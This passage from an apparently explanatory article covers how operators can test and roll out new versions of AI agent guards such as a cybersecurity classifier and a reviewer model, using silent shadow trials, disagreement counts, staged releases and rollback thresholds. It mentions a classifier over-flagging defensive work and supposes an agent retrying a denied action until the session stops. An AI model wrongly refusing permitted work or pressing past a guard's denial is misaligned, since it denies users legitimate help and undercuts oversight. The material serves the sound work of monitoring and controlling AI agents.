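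None of this makes either guard more accurate. According to the article, the cybersecurity classifier still flagged defensive work after the release, and flags from one session affected later, unrelated sessions in the same account. OpenAI's pages don't confirm either point. If flags did carry over between sessions, OpenAI had not finished moving to request-level checks.

The August change also makes Auto-review harder to measure. If more actions go to the reviewer, denials can rise even if its judgment stays the same. An operator comparing July with August should calculate denials per reviewed action, separately for the specialised models, whose users probably attempt riskier actions.

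### Changing a guard that people are using

An operator can make most mistakes of this kind harmless by first running the new guard without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's newer classifiers this way on live traffic.

The first step is to log a new version number for the guard whenever anything that can change a verdict changes, including what information the guard receives. Codex's November release notes list a change that reserves space in Guardian's input for the results of certain commands, which could alter verdicts without any edit to the policy. OpenAI keeps the policy in a public repository, so old versions are easy to recover. But OpenAI also lets companies customise the policy, and those that do should repeat their own tests after an update.

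Next, the new guard judges the same actions as the old one, but only the old one's verdicts take effect. Suppose both judge 100,000 actions:

| | New guard denies | New guard allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old guard denies | 800 | 100 |
| Old guard allows | 700 | 98,400 |

People need to read only the 800 actions on which the guards disagree, because errors that both guards make don't affect the comparison. Suppose that 70 of the 700 newly denied actions are violations and 630 are acceptable, and that 10 of the 100 newly allowed actions are violations and 90 are acceptable. The new guard then stops 60 more violations (70 − 10) and wrongly denies 540 more acceptable actions (630 − 90), which is nine more wrong denials for each extra violation it stops.

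Whether that is worth it depends on the violations. The reviewers should also look for patterns in the errors. If 500 of the 630 false denials are uploads to private repositories, the team can correct the rule that covers them before any user notices.

Some disagreements between the old and new guards will be random, and running the old guard twice on the same sample shows how many to expect. A silent trial can't show how the agent would react to a new denial, because the denial isn't enforced. The agent might find a safer route, or it might retry until the session stops.

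For that, the operator has to release the new guard to a small share of users. It should choose whole accounts, so that nobody switches between versions from one request to the next, and include some from each important group. In the earlier example, a random 1% of the 10,000 users would be 100 people, with a 37% chance of including no security engineers. The trial could then show no problems even if the guard were unusable for the people most likely to trigger it.

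Before this release, the team should write down which results would make it roll the release back. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad numbers for a version it has spent weeks on. Trębacz and colleagues list several measures that OpenAI watches in production, any of which could serve as a rollback condition. They include the denial rate, added delay, how often users override the reviewer, and which commands often need review.

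For example, suppose the old guard denies 0.9% of reviewed actions. The team could decide to restore it if the new guard denies more than 1.5% of the first 5,000 actions it reviews. That threshold is 75 denials, compared with 45 expected at the old rate, and chance alone would rarely produce such a difference if denials were independent. Denials from the same account may not be independent, so the team should also check how many accounts the denials came from.

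A limit on denials does not protect against a guard that has become too lenient. The team also needs a second condition, such as rolling back the change if recall on a fixed set of known violations falls below 90%. It can run the guard on that set every day without involving users.

The old version must also be ready to use. If the reviewer's prompt is part of the program that people install, as the July version numbers suggest, a rollback reaches only users who install the next update. An operator that keeps the prompt on its own servers can restore the old one for everyone at once.
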